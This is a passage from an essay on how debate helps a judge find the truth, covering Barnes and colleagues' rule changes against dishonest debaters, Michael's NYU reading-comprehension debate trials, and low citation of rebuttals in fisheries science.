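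This is the clearest experimental support for the idea that debaters who keep changing their argument can stop a debate from reaching the truth. The correct answers were known, so Barnes and colleagues could be sure that one debater was avoiding the point. In response, they introduced strict rules. Each debater presents an argument of two to four claims and objects to parts of the other's. The debaters then choose one disputed objection, and the next round covers only that. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

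Dishonest debaters then began to exploit ambiguous words. Suppose one of them says that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. Asked for details, he says that there are five up to 10, and then that there are three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, the last claim is true, but he has counted 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, the claim is false, because 7 is the only prime in that range. He can use whichever meaning suits the objection he is answering, like the nutritionist who retreated to a weaker claim about sugar.

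The honest debater could explain this to the judge, but she often couldn't do it clearly within the 250-character limit for an argument. In the iceberg problem, for example, "the iceberg's displacement" had several reasonable meanings, and the answer depended on which one the debater intended.

The team's solution was cross-examination, in which a debater can ask what an earlier statement meant and get an answer from someone who doesn't know how the argument has developed since. With AI systems, an earlier saved copy of the opponent could answer. For people, the team suggested debating in pairs. If Ruth suspects Omar of changing the meaning of a claim, she can ask his partner, who has seen the debate only up to that claim, what it meant. Omar therefore has a good reason to decide what he means at the start and tell his partner. The team found cross-examination promising in several examples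 but hadn't yet tested the version with partners.

None of these rules solved the problem that the honest debater may know an argument is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. For example, mathematicians have proved that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has smaller factors, but nobody has publicly found them. A dishonest debater could claim that it has no factor below some carefully chosen number and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which to challenge.

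A skilled debater can hide a mistake like this in an ordinary argument. He splits his false conclusion into two claims so that the mistake seems equally likely to be in either, then splits each claim in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and perhaps only one is false. An opponent who has to guess which one to challenge will nearly always pick a true claim and lose. The auditor would have had the same trouble if he had known the true total but not the individual payments.

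Later in 2020 the team reported that debaters could build such arguments for all the physics questions it was studying. A judge can't just distrust long arguments, because some true conclusions need them. The honest debater may also know the answer mainly from experience that she can't put into words. Breaking an argument into steps doesn't help a judge check that kind of knowledge.

Even without deliberate tricks, following a single sub-claim suits some arguments much better than others. The treasurer's total is wrong if any of its parts is wrong. But under these rules, the historian with twenty small arguments would lose the whole debate if he lost one of them. In the Rootclaim debate, Miller could have chosen Mr Chen's illness, won on that point, and proved very little about the origin of the virus. The team also proposed that debaters could instead give probabilities and score points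 for accuracy, but debaters would then need to estimate how much each sub-claim matters.

Debate worked better when the judge could check the evidence directly. Julian Michael describes one such experiment in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He and his colleagues hired competitive debaters, including about half of New York University's debate team, to argue over the answers to questions about a long story that the judge hadn't read. The debaters could show the judge verified quotations from the story. In other trials, the judge talked to a single adviser, who had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. In both setups, a judge who guessed would have been right half the time.

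In 2023, Michael and colleagues reported that judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after talking to a single adviser. The judge's verdict therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 5 after a debate, compared with about 3 after talking to an adviser. Debates were also about a third shorter. Alicia Parrish and colleagues had earlier found that debate didn't help in experiments where people wrote only one or two rounds of arguments about similar questions.

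This is good evidence that a reader can learn more from two opponents than from one advocate who may be misleading her. It doesn't show that a debate is better than advice from a neutral expert, which readers can sometimes get. The questions also had clear answers in a text that everyone trusted, whereas experts arguing about AI or the origin of a virus often disagree about how strong the evidence is. The physics trials are a better guide to those disputes, because their questions couldn't be settled by quoting a text.

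### Readers who never see the reply

Unlike a judge, most readers of a published debate don't have to listen to both sides. Scientists often publish a rebuttal when they think a paper is wrong, and anyone who later uses the paper can look up the rebuttal. Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn tested whether people do this in a 2011 study of seven prominent fisheries papers, all from *Nature* or *Science*.

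Other researchers had cited the seven papers 2,982 times and their 24 rebuttals only 323 times, according to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011). On average, an original paper received 17 times as many citations per year as a rebuttal. Banobi and colleagues rated how far each later paper accepted the original's conclusions, on a scale where 5 meant full support and 3 meant neutrality. Even authors who cited a rebuttal moved only from about 5 to about 3 on average, and 8% of the papers that cited a rebuttal claimed that it supported the original.

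As The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is something fishy going on* (2011) points out, this was a small study of a single field. Hilborn had also written rebuttals, so he had a personal interest in whether anyone read them. Moving from full support to neutrality may be a sensible response to a rebuttal, since the critics can be wrong too. The low citation counts are more worrying, because they suggest that many readers never learned of the dispute.

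A 2006 paper by Boris Worm and colleagues on the loss of ocean species included a projection that all the world's fisheries would collapse by 2048. The press release emphasised the projection, newspapers repeated it, and other scientists wrote ten rebuttals. Branch (2013), in *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper*, examined 664 later papers that cited the paper and found that only 11% mentioned the projection. Scientists who cite such a paper for something else have little reason to mention the rebuttals, so citation counts probably exaggerate how many scientists were misled.

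Hilborn wrote three of those ten rebuttals. He and Worm then met when an American radio programme invited them both to discuss the subject, and discovered that they agreed about more than their articles suggested. They assembled a group of scientists from both camps, pooled their data, and published a joint paper in *Science* in 2009. They reported that fishing pressure had recently fallen in five of the ten ecosystems they had studied most closely, but that 63% of assessed fish stocks worldwide still needed to recover.
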